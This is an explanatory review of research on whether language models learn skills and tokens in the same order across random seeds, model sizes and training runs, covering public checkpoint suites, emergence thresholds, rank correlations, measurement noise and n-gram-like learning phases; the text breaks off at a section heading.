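# Do language models learn skills in the same order? Consistency across random seeds, model sizes and training runs

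## What would it mean for models to learn skills in the same order?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The longest stage of building one is pretraining, in which the model goes through a very large collection of documents and predicts the next token at each position. An algorithm compares a batch of predictions with the tokens that actually followed, then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens more probable. Each adjustment is called a step. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, each trained for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in all.

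The algorithm is designed to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model with a loss of 2.3 has a perplexity of about 10, which means that its uncertainty is on average the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

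Loss falls smoothly over a training run, but Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that particular abilities often do not improve smoothly. A model can acquire a skill suddenly while the loss curve shows nothing unusual. A skill such as adding two numbers affects only a small share of the tokens in ordinary text, so even a large improvement in it barely changes the average loss.

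To find out when a model learned a skill, researchers need copies of the model saved during training. Developers save these copies, called checkpoints, mainly so that they can resume training after a crash, and some publish them. Researchers give each checkpoint the same test and find the first one whose score passes a chosen threshold; the choice of threshold affects the result. That checkpoint is the skill's emergence time in that run, whether the skill appeared suddenly or gradually. The ranking of skills by emergence time is the run's acquisition order.

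A training run also involves chance. The initial weights are random, and the software shuffles the documents before the model sees them. The initial weights and the shuffled order both depend on the random seed, a number that the developer sets at the start. The software behind Pythia shuffles whole documents and then packs them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order. For this reason, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order" in *PolyPythias*.

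Changing the random seed is about the smallest change anyone can make to a training run. If a model learns two skills in a different order when only the seed changes, their order in any single run is partly luck. Changing the model's size, data or overall design is a stricter test of whether the order stays the same.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that language models "develop in the same way" can mean at least four things:

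- Runs end with similar scores.
- Runs pass through similar phases, a phase being a stretch of training with a recognisable kind of change, such as a flat start or a burst of rapid gains.
- Runs learn skills in the same order.
- Runs learn each skill at the same time.

The table shows the step at which each of four skills emerges in four imaginary runs of 100,000 steps. All the runs finish with the same high scores on these skills.

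| Run | Copying a word | Forming plurals | Naming capital cities | Two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| B | 70,000 | 75,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 |
| C | 2,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| D | 3,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 | 90,000 |

Runs A and B end with similar scores but go through different phases. A learns three skills early and addition much later, while B learns nothing for 70,000 steps and then learns all the skills at once. Runs A and C have the same phases but a different order, because plurals and capitals swap places within the early burst. Runs A and D have the same order but different timing, with each skill taking 1.5 times as many steps to appear in D.

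Two runs that learn every skill at the same time also learn them in the same order, but few other similarities between runs imply one another. Runs A and B share an order but have different phases, so evidence of a shared order is not evidence of shared phases, or the reverse. Similar scores are even weaker evidence of either. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size that differ only in seed reach similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but agree only moderately on individual answers.

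The spacing of the checkpoints limits which differences in order we can detect. If the developer of these four runs had saved a copy only every 20,000 steps, copying, plurals and capitals would all first show up at step 20,000 in A, C and D, and the reversal between A and C would look like a tie.

A developer can use the appearance of an easy skill as an early warning of a dangerous one only if the easy skill reliably comes first, and early enough for the developer to act. If the order reverses in some runs, a model could fail a test for the easy skill when it already has the dangerous one, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the dangerous skill had not yet appeared.

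### The checkpoint suites

Testing these claims requires public training runs with many checkpoints, which only a handful of groups release. Biderman and colleagues designed Pythia for this purpose. It comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), all trained on the same data in the same order. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. The early checkpoints matter because a model changes quickly at first. The suite also includes a second model of each size, trained on a version of the data without near-duplicate documents. Removing the duplicates shrank the dataset to 207 billion tokens, so these models went through it about one and a half times.

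Because the data are identical, a researcher who compares two Pythia sizes can rule out the data as the reason for a difference. But with only one run per size on each version of the data, the researcher can't tell whether the 1.4-billion model learned something before the 410-million model because it is larger or because its random seed happened to favor it. The learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) also differs between sizes, falling from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest.

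For PolyPythias, Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more runs at each of five smaller Pythia sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), using Pythia's settings and checkpoint schedule. Including the original runs, there are ten seeds per size and fifty runs in total. The new seeds change both the initial weights and the batch composition, so a difference between two of these runs could come from either.

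The drawback is that models of this size cannot do some of the tasks. On four of the eight benchmarks in the PolyPythias paper (the harder ARC questions, LogiQA, WSC and WinoGrande), models of every size did no better than guessing. A skill that never appears has no emergence time, even if the run is repeated with more seeds.

The larger models come mostly from two groups. One is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the OLMo family. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, by Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), covers models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and thousands of checkpoints between them. The 7-billion-parameter model uses about 4.2 million tokens per step and the 13-billion-parameter model uses twice that, so comparisons across models have to count tokens rather than steps. The first available checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model comes after 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right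 asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), whereas Pythia has ten checkpoints before that point. Any skills that OLMo 2 7B learns in its first billion tokens are therefore tied in the measured order.

Walsh and colleagues repeated only the short final stage of OLMo 2's training with different data orders. After the main pretraining, they trained on selected high-quality text three times for the 7-billion-parameter model and four times for each of the two larger ones, reshuffling the data each time, and averaged the results. The runs for each model share all earlier training, so they can't be used to determine the order in which it learned its basic skills.

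Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released all the intermediate checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter model. The training data are new, adding a large set of academic PDFs and giving more weight to documents that score well on quality. The checkpoints used in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) run from step 0 to step 1,413,814 of the main training stage, in places only 1,000 steps apart. Ai2 presents Olmo Hybrid, released in March 2026, as a controlled comparison with Olmo 3 7B in which the architecture changes. Ai2 also mentions many intermediate checkpoints in the model card, so researchers can study whether a model with a different architecture learns skills in a different order.

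*LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023), a project to publish everything about a training run, began with two models of 6.7 billion parameters, Amber and Crystal (CrystalCoder in the paper). Amber learned from a thoroughly mixed collection, mostly English web text with a good deal of code, in 360 equal chunks with a checkpoint after each. Crystal started with 345 billion tokens of general text, went on to a mixture of text and code, and finished mainly on Python and web languages. If Crystal picks up a programming skill later than Amber, this schedule is the obvious explanation, but the two models also differ in architecture and hardware. In Amber's training, the team also skipped four chunks that produced loss values that were not numbers, and every restart reset the optimizer, the part of the training algorithm that keeps a running record of past updates.

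LLM360 followed with two much larger models. The first, *K2*, has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The second, *K2-V2*, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, with several checkpoints from each stage. On 3 September 2026, MBZUAI (2026), the Abu Dhabi university where many of the LLM360 researchers work, launched K2 Horizon, a series of six models from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, with weights, code and training data. The largest is about thirty times the size of the largest Pythia model. The series could become the best test so far of how size affects the order in which models learn skills, if the release includes intermediate checkpoints and all six models were trained on the same data.

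| Suite | Parameters | Seeds per size | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoint spacing | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B, eight sizes | 1 on each version of the data | 300B | 154 per run: doubling up to step 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1B tokens) | Size; duplicates in the data |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M, five sizes | 10, with the original run | 300B | Same as Pythia | Seed; size |
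| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 1 | 3.9T, 5T, 6.1T | Thousands in all; the 7B series starts at 1B tokens | Size, with batch size and learning rate |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 1 | Up to 5.9T | From step 0, in places every 1,000 steps | Size; data, against OLMo 2 |
| Amber | 6.7B | 1 | 1.26T | 360, one per 3.5B tokens | Data and design, against Crystal |
| Crystal | 6.7B | 1 | 1.38T | 143, on average one per 9.7B tokens | Data and design, against Amber; data mix by stage |
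| K2-V2 | 70B | 1 | About 12T | Several per stage | Data mix by stage |

Studies seldom use all of these checkpoints, because testing each one takes computing time. Van der Wal and colleagues tested every 10,000th step from step 3,000, a gap of 21 billion tokens. Liu, Sun and colleagues took about twenty checkpoints per model from at most the first trillion tokens. Findings about order are only as precise as the spacing between the tested checkpoints, which can be much wider than the spacing between the released ones.

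So the suites with many seeds contain only small models, and the large models are single runs. The earlier multi-seed projects that van der Wal and colleagues review do not change this. The MultiBERTs are 25 runs of BERT, an older type of model that does not generate text, and only five of them have intermediate checkpoints. Another team released ten runs of GPT-2 with 600 checkpoints each, but the models have at most 355 million parameters. Madaan and colleagues came closest to a large multi-seed suite in 2024, when they trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens, changing only the seed, but the checkpoints were still not public when the PolyPythias paper appeared.

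Liu, Sun and colleagues compared the order of skills across OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia models, but excluded models with fewer than 410 million parameters because they did too poorly on the tasks. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million parameters, so the two sets of evidence overlap only at that size. For larger models, researchers have to compare runs that differ in data, design and seed all at once. An order that two such runs share has held despite all those differences, but when the orders don't match, any of the differences could be the cause, including the seed.

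## How is the order measured, and what can a high correlation hide?

Researchers test every checkpoint on the same tasks to get a curve of scores for each task. They turn each curve into an emergence time, rank the tasks by that time, and compare the ranking with another run's, usually with a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

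Liu and colleagues followed this procedure with 91 tasks. Fifty-three are simple, such as giving the plural of a noun or the capital of a country. The other 38 are composite tasks, which chain simpler ones, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. Choices like these can change the correlation a good deal, even for the same models.

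### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed accuracy, such as 80%. A relative threshold is a fixed fraction, such as half, of the best accuracy that the same model ever reaches on the task. If a(t) is the accuracy at checkpoint t, the emergence times are:

- for an absolute threshold θ, the first t at which a(t) ≥ θ
- for a relative threshold α, the first t at which a(t) ≥ α × (the highest a in the whole run)

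The two rules can disagree about which skill came first. Here are invented scores for one model on two skills:

| Tokens seen | Accuracy on X | Accuracy on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 100 billion | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 150 billion | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 200 billion | 0.90 | 0.30 |

With an absolute threshold of 0.5, X emerges at 100 billion tokens and Y never does, so X comes first. With a relative threshold of half the maximum, X must reach 0.45, which it again does at 100 billion tokens. Y must reach only 0.15 and has already passed that at 50 billion, so Y comes first, even though the model never gets a third of the Y questions right. If Y is a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone scores 0.25, so the relative threshold counts the model as having learned Y when it was doing no better than chance.

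Liu and colleagues found that their models agreed much less on the order under relative thresholds, and they suspect the reason is that a weak model can pass such a threshold early without being able to do the task. A relative threshold also depends on the best score of the whole run, so nobody can apply it until the run ends. But absolute thresholds are somewhat arbitrary too. If the threshold is 80%, a model that levels off at 79% counts as never having learned the skill. And a score of 50% is pure guessing on yes-or-no questions but good on questions with five options.

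*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) estimates when induction heads emerge without using a threshold. An induction head is a part of a model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. The study fits a chain of straight lines to each curve and estimates the emergence point from the fit. This makes the estimate less sensitive to one odd score, but the method needs a curve with a clear bend.

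### Steps, tokens or perplexity

Within a single run, skills appear in the same order whether we count steps or tokens, because both only go up. The choice matters when we compare learning times between runs.

Training steps are a poor way to compare progress between runs that use different amounts of text per step, as the OLMo 2 models do. Counting tokens solves that problem, but a larger model usually learns more from the same text, so two models at the same token count can be at quite different stages.

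Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, therefore compared models of different sizes at equal perplexity, which removes differences in overall learning speed. Runs A and D in the earlier table, where every skill takes 1.5 times as long in D, would probably look much the same. This comparison works only if the models share a vocabulary, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions per sentence and gets a higher perplexity for predicting the same text equally well. For this reason, Choshen and colleagues could not directly compare their GPT-2 models with Transformer-XL, a model of a different design. Developers also can't use perplexity in place of training time to work out lead time, which is how much training is left before the next skill appears.

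Choshen and colleagues listed each model's accuracy on 67 grammar tests at each point in training and correlated the lists from different models, rather than calculating emergence times. A high correlation means that the same tests are easy for both models at that point. This is only indirect evidence of learning order, because two models can have the same score on a test while one is improving and the other is getting worse.

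### Two ways to compare rankings

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are the usual rank correlations. For n skills without ties, rho is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a skill's ranks in the two runs, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences over all skills. Tau looks at pairs of skills instead. If both runs learn the two skills in the same order, the pair is concordant, and if they learn them in opposite orders, it is discordant. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

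τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau's denominator is the total number of pairs. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that without ties, tau is twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus 1. A tau of 0.6 therefore means the runs agree on 80% of pairs. Rho is harder to interpret. Because it squares the differences in rank, it is more sensitive than tau to a skill that moves far in the order.

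Suppose that one run learns ten invented skills in order from 1 to 10, and another learns them in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10, 9. Every skill has moved by one place, so Σd² is 10 and rho is 1 − 60/990, or 0.94. Of the 45 pairs, 40 are concordant and 5 discordant, so tau is 35/45, or 0.78. Both numbers look high, but the runs disagree on five of the nine pairs that are adjacent in the first run. If one of those five pairs is a precursor task and the dangerous capability it is meant to warn of, the second run learns the capability first and the warning comes too late.

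Adding more skills makes swaps between neighbors harder to see in the correlation. If we swap every neighboring pair among 90 skills instead of 10, rho rises to 0.999 and tau to 0.98. The extra pairs are mostly skills far apart in the order, which give no information about whether two close skills will swap.

### Skills that neither model learns

Some tasks never reach the threshold. Liu and colleagues tie these for last place, as if they had emerged just after training ended. Twelve of their 38 composite tasks require spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training.

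In another invented case with ten tasks, neither model ever learns six of them, and the models learn the other four in exactly opposite orders. The six unlearned tasks share the average of places 5 to 10, which is 7.5. The formula for rho above is exact only without ties, so here we calculate an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. The result is 55/65, or about 0.85. If we drop the six unlearned tasks, rho is −1.

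The 0.85 is correct. Both models found the same four tasks easier than the other six, which accounts for the 24 concordant pairs, while 6 pairs are discordant and 15 are tied. But the 0.85 mostly reflects agreement about which tasks are too hard, and a reader could easily mistake that for agreement about the order of learning. Tau-b, the usual version of tau for tied data, leaves the ties out of the denominator and gives 0.6. It helps to report how many tasks neither model learned, along with the correlation for the rest.

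Last place can also mean different things in different runs, because runs differ in length. A Pythia run ends after 300 billion tokens, while Liu and colleagues followed other models for up to 1 trillion. A skill that a Pythia model lacks at the end might have appeared with more training.

### Tasks of very different difficulty

Two models can also get a high correlation because the task set runs from trivial to very hard. If both models learn five easy skills before five hard ones, but in random order within each group, the expected rho is still 0.76. With 80 skills in four difficulty groups of 20, again in random order within each group, it is 0.94. Such a result shows that models learn copying before algebra, as most people would expect, but not whether they learn skills of similar difficulty, such as plurals and capital cities, in a consistent order.

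Statistical significance doesn't help much, because a significant result only suggests that the two orders are related, and they almost always are when the tasks include both trivial and very hard ones. It makes more sense to calculate the correlation within groups of tasks of similar difficulty, or to compare the models with something that learns in a very different way.

Choshen and colleagues compared their neural models with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting how often each continuation occurs in its training data. If the grammar tests alone made any two models agree, the 5-gram model's results should have correlated highly with those of a neural model with the same average accuracy. They did not, so the agreement between the neural models can't just be a product of the tests.

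### Errors in the emergence times

The correlations so far assume that each emergence time is right, but these times are often wrong, and one reason is the spacing of the checkpoints. Liu and colleagues describe their checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens apart, although twenty checkpoints spread over 1 trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart. With about twenty checkpoints and one shared last place, 91 tasks can have only about 21 different emergence times, an average of more than four tasks per time. When Liu and colleagues checked whether simple tasks emerge before the composites built from them, they counted ties as successes. Wider spacing produces more ties, which makes that claim easier to confirm.

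Small tests add another error. One task has only 5 questions and two have 10, while the translation tasks each have more than 170. A model with a true accuracy of 60% has a 17% chance of getting at least eight out of ten questions right. Over five checkpoints at that accuracy, the chance that at least one reaches 80% would be about 60% if the scores were independent. The actual chance is lower because every checkpoint gets the same questions. Since the rule takes the first checkpoint above the threshold, lucky scores make skills with short tests appear too early. This happens in every model, which can make the models look more alike than they are.

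Adding questions to a test does not remove every measurement error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the particular set of questions chosen, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Some of the data noise cancels out when we compare two models on the same test, but not when we compare two skills in one model, because each skill has its own questions. Simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) show that variation due to the choice of prompt does not shrink as the number of questions grows.

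The test format can greatly affect when a skill seems to appear. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, tested models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, in two formats. In the standard format, the model sees the options and chooses a letter. In the cloze format, the model's answer is the option whose text it rates as the most likely continuation. After 210 billion tokens of training, the 7-billion-parameter models scored 26% in the standard format, where guessing gives 25%, and 37% in the cloze format. A 13-billion-parameter model suddenly improved on the standard format at around 800 billion tokens. A researcher who used only that format would conclude that the knowledge arrived hundreds of billions of tokens later than it did.

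An error in a score shifts the skill's emergence time more when accuracy is rising slowly. If a score is uncertain by 3 points and accuracy is rising by 10 points per billion tokens, the emergence time is uncertain by 0.3 billion tokens. If accuracy is rising by 1 point per 10 billion tokens, the uncertainty is 30 billion tokens, and the skill can easily change places with others in the order.

Some skills also appear and then disappear. Choshen and colleagues found grammar tests on which a model did well at first and then got steadily worse, in some cases falling to nearly 0%. An early model can pass one of these tests with a simple shortcut, always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself". The first-checkpoint rule then counts the skill as learned early and ignores the later decline. In one of their checks, Liu and colleagues required a task to stay above the threshold for three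 checkpoints in a row, which excludes a single lucky score but not a shortcut that works for three checkpoints or more.

Researchers sometimes drop troublesome tests. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi model, removed four of its ten benchmarks because their scores were volatile or did not track training progress. That makes sense for monitoring a run, but in a study of order it could hide real disagreement, because skills that appear and disappear during training are among the most likely to differ between runs.

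### When the metric produces the jump

A skill can seem to appear suddenly because of how we score it. The debate began with models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the metric. If p is the probability of getting one token right, and the answer has L tokens that all have to be right, then roughly

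accuracy ≈ p^L

This treats the tokens as independent, which the paper acknowledges is not strictly true. Suppose p rises evenly through 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Accuracy on a ten-token answer is then 0.01, 0.03, 0.11, 0.35 and 1. Although p improves at a constant rate, the graph of accuracy looks flat and then shoots up.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the strict metric but added more questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the task scored slightly better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities listed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

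The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of a single model, where it affects the order in which skills emerge as well as how suddenly they do. To reach 80% accuracy, a model needs p = 0.80 for a one-token answer but about 0.96 for a five-token answer. Two skills with the same curve for p would therefore emerge at different times if their answers differed in length. Because all models take the same tests, the skill with longer answers tends to emerge later in every model, so some of the agreement between models comes from the scoring.

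*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible before claiming that an ability emerged. Continuous scores, such as the probability of the correct answer, are also less noisy. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of different models' scores on a benchmark by how much one model's score varies between checkpoints. For MBPP, a set of programming problems, this ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 when they switched from the share of problems solved to bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length.

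But a continuous score has no obvious point at which a model has learned the skill. A model can assign a fairly high probability to the correct program and still never write one that works, and for a dangerous capability it matters whether the model can do the task. The choice of metric also doesn't explain every jump. The sudden improvement that Madaan and colleagues saw on MMLU also appeared in a continuous score. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists jumps that the metric doesn't explain, including results that fall into two clusters across seeds.

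### Another seed as a baseline

To tell whether model family affects the order of learning, we also need to compare runs of the same model with different seeds. Suppose that models from two families have a rank correlation of 0.80. The family makes a real difference if two seeds correlate at 0.98, but adds little to the variation between seeds if they also correlate at about 0.80. Choshen and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that changing the training data lowered the correlation more than changing the seed did.

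Madaan and colleagues measured how much ordinary benchmark scores vary between seeds. In their ten runs, the seed changed only the initial weights, not the data order. The table gives the standard deviation across the ten seeds, averaged over 21 checkpoints, next to the usual margin of error for a test of that length.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | 95% margin of error (points) |
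|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (finishing a description) | 10,042 | 0.21 | ±0.93 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 0.80 | ±2.74 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | ±3.98 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | ±8.30 |

Even if we double the standard deviations to make them comparable with the margins, the seed matters less than the choice of questions. But in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), variation between runs was about twice the margin of error of a 1,000-question test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly across seeds on most benchmarks, even with the data order fixed, although HellaSwag was fairly stable. The size of the seed effect seems to depend on the training setup and the benchmark, so a study of order needs its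 own repeated runs.

Training a large model several times to see how much its scores vary between runs is usually too expensive. Heineman and colleagues offer a cheaper way to estimate this variation, based on ten 1-billion-parameter runs with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores moved a lot between the last checkpoints of one run also varied a lot between runs (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A developer with a single run can therefore get a rough idea of which benchmarks are unreliable.

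This doesn't tell the developer how uncertain an emergence time is. Imagine ten runs in which a skill jumps from 0% to 100%, earlier in some runs than in others. The runs agree perfectly before the first jump and after the last one, so the last checkpoints would show no variation. Once five runs have jumped, five score 0% and five score 100%, which is the largest disagreement possible. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates noise for individual questions from eight PolyPythias seeds, but averages it over ten checkpoints on the assumption that the noise stays about the same throughout training. That may be reasonable for skills that improve gradually, but it would miss a short period in which some runs have a skill and others don't.

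## Do separate runs learn tokens and grammar in the same sequence?

Since pretraining trains a model to predict the next token, the most direct way to compare two runs is to check which tokens each can predict at each point in training. This comparison needs no answer format, covers hundreds of thousands of cases instead of a few dozen tasks, and works from the first steps, long before a model can pass any benchmark.

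### Common words first, then longer phrases

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained the same 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model five times, changing the random seed and shuffling the data again each time. They had every run continue 100 pieces of text at different checkpoints. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000 steps, the models could usually finish a sentence coherently but still repeated themselves.

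This looks like progress through a series of n-gram models, the family to which the earlier 5-gram model belongs. A unigram model knows only how common each word is, so its best guess is always a word like "the". A bigram model also uses the previous word, and so on:

P(word | previous n − 1 words) = count(those words followed by the word) / count(those words)

Chang and colleagues compared the predictions of five training runs with those of n-gram models built from the same training data. The runs' predictions were closest to the unigram model's at around step 1,000, and then to those of the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in turn.

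Five runs of one small model can't show whether this sequence depends on the type of model. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) repeated the comparison on 1,418 checkpoints from a much more varied set of runs.

| Models | Architecture | Parameters | Seeds per size | Training data | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
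| Pythia, with PolyPythias | Transformer | 14M to 12B | 10 up to 410M, 1 above | The Pile | 300B |
| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | 117M, 345M | 4 | OpenWebText | About 210B |
| Parc-Pythia | Transformer | 160M | 6 | OpenWebText | About 2B |
| Parc-Mamba | Mamba | 130M | 6 | OpenWebText | About 2B |
| Parc-RWKV | RWKV | 169M | 6 | OpenWebText | About 2B |

A transformer, the usual design for language models, can access any earlier token directly. Mamba and RWKV compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, which they update token by token. Michaelov and colleagues trained the 18 Parc models themselves. For each seed, they gave all three architectures the same text at the same steps, so the data can't explain any difference between them.

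The test set had more than 110,000 words, each in its own sentence from the web. None of the sentences occurred in the training data, so a model couldn't do well by remembering them. The researchers then asked how much of a model's log-probability for each word they could predict from three simple quantities:

- the word's frequency, which is its unigram probability
- its 5-gram probability, given the four words before it
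- how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words

For the third, they used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings. They averaged the vectors of the preceding words and measured the cosine of the angle between that average and the word's own vector. After "the nurse took the patient to the", "hospital" should score higher than "airport".

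A linear regression gives each quantity a weight:

log P(model) ≈ b₀ + b₁ × log P(unigram) + b₂ × log P(5-gram) + b₃ × similarity

The regression weights went through the same three phases in every model. First, the frequency weight rose sharply from about zero and the similarity weight rose with it, while the 5-gram weight dipped slightly below zero. Then the frequency weight fell and the 5-gram weight climbed. Finally, the weights gradually settled. In a separate analysis without the regression, the correlation with each n-gram model again peaked in order from n = 1 to n = 5, and this also happened in Mamba and RWKV.

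Michaelov and colleagues report that the three quantities explain the most variance in the models' predictions, between 86% and 98% depending on the model, when the weight on frequency is highest. A model at that stage does little more than reproduce how common words are, so word frequencies predict its output well. The fit then drops quickly, although the three quantities still explain at least half of the variance even in the largest models. It drops furthest in the largest Pythia models during the last phase, when they are already ahead of the smaller ones on benchmarks. Their advantage probably comes from the part of their predictions that the three quantities don't explain.

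The timing was much less consistent than the phases. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of the two Open-GPT2 sizes was first. The models trained on OpenWebText reached the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though their training steps used only a quarter as many tokens. The measured times are also rough, because Michaelov and colleagues tested 20 checkpoints per Pythia run, mostly at doubling intervals. A peak could be anywhere from half to twice the step they recorded.

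The predictions of the 18 Parc models also correlated with each other at 0.93 or higher at every tested step from step 80 onwards, both between seeds and between architectures. This is strong evidence that architecture matters little early in training. But these runs ended after about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of a Pythia run, when models are still mostly learning common words and short phrases. They can't show whether a Mamba model would learn arithmetic before or after translation.

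The researchers also excluded one of the five Open-GPT2 seeds because of a known problem with its larger model. That is reasonable for describing normal training, but excluding odd runs also makes runs look more alike.

Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They measured the distance between the Pythia models' predicted probabilities and those of unigram and bigram models. The distance first shrank and then grew, as expected if a model learns simple statistics early and later moves beyond them. They found the same bias toward learning simple statistics first in image classifiers, so it isn't specific to language.

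Token frequency is one reason to expect separate runs to learn in a similar order. An untrained model with 50,000 tokens gives each about the same probability. Raising the probability of "the" improves predictions at a large share of positions in any text, so almost every batch pushes the weights in that direction. A particular five-word phrase comes up rarely and produces a much weaker push. The seed changes which documents are in a batch, but hardly changes how common "the" is.

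### How well do runs agree about a single token?

Two runs can both move from unigrams to bigrams and still learn particular tokens at different times. To check whether this happened, Chang and colleagues followed a million tokens, each in its own context, through 222 checkpoints of all five runs. They measured each token's surprisal, which is its loss in bits (−log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct token).

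The surprisal of a single token fluctuates a lot during training, so they first fitted a smooth curve to it. The age of acquisition is the logarithm of the step at which this curve is first halfway from chance to its lowest point. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance is 15.6 bits. If the curve's lowest point is 3.6 bits, the run has acquired the token when the curve first reaches 9.6 bits.

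Forgettability is the sum of all the rises in a token's surprisal curve. If surprisal falls to 4 bits, climbs to 7 and then falls to 3, forgettability is 3 bits. Cross-run variability is the squared distance between two runs' curves for the same token, averaged over all pairs of runs.

| Measure | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Final surprisal (average over the last quarter of training) | 0.98 |
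| Age of acquisition | 0.84 |
| Forgettability | 0.79 |
| Fluctuation during the last quarter of training | 0.65 |

The runs agree almost perfectly on how hard each token is to predict at the end of training, and somewhat less on when they learn it. Tokens' learning curves are also very similar across runs. A typical token's curve in one run is closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

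The correlation between the runs' surprisals is highest when they match the unigram model, falls slowly until they approach the 5-gram model, and then rises for the rest of training. The correlation stays above 0.95 from step 1,000 on, so the dip is small, but the dip suggests that the runs differ most in what they learn just after the simplest statistics.

Rare tokens and tokens that are improbable given the previous four vary most between runs. Long or unusual contexts add a little more variation. Nouns vary more than verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and punctuation marks vary a good deal even though models learn them early. When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the later pieces vary more than words that form a single token. But these properties are weak predictors, together accounting for only 28% of the differences in variability between tokens. Chang and colleagues expect specialist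 vocabulary, such as medical and legal terms, to come late and to differ between models.

Age of acquisition is defined by a relative threshold, so a token can have an early age even if the model never learns it. Among 122 tokens that were both in the 1% least probable under the 5-gram model and in the 1% with the earliest ages, 96% never had a surprisal more than 5% below chance.

Frequency alone explains 76% of the variance in age of acquisition averaged over the five runs. Suppose that a token's age in each run is the sum of a part due to frequency, another part that all the runs share, and a part specific to the run. Removing the frequency part then lowers the correlation between runs from 0.84 to roughly 0.5. This estimate suggests that much of the shared order is just the order from common tokens to rare ones, but that frequency doesn't explain all of the agreement.

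### Sudden drops for single tokens

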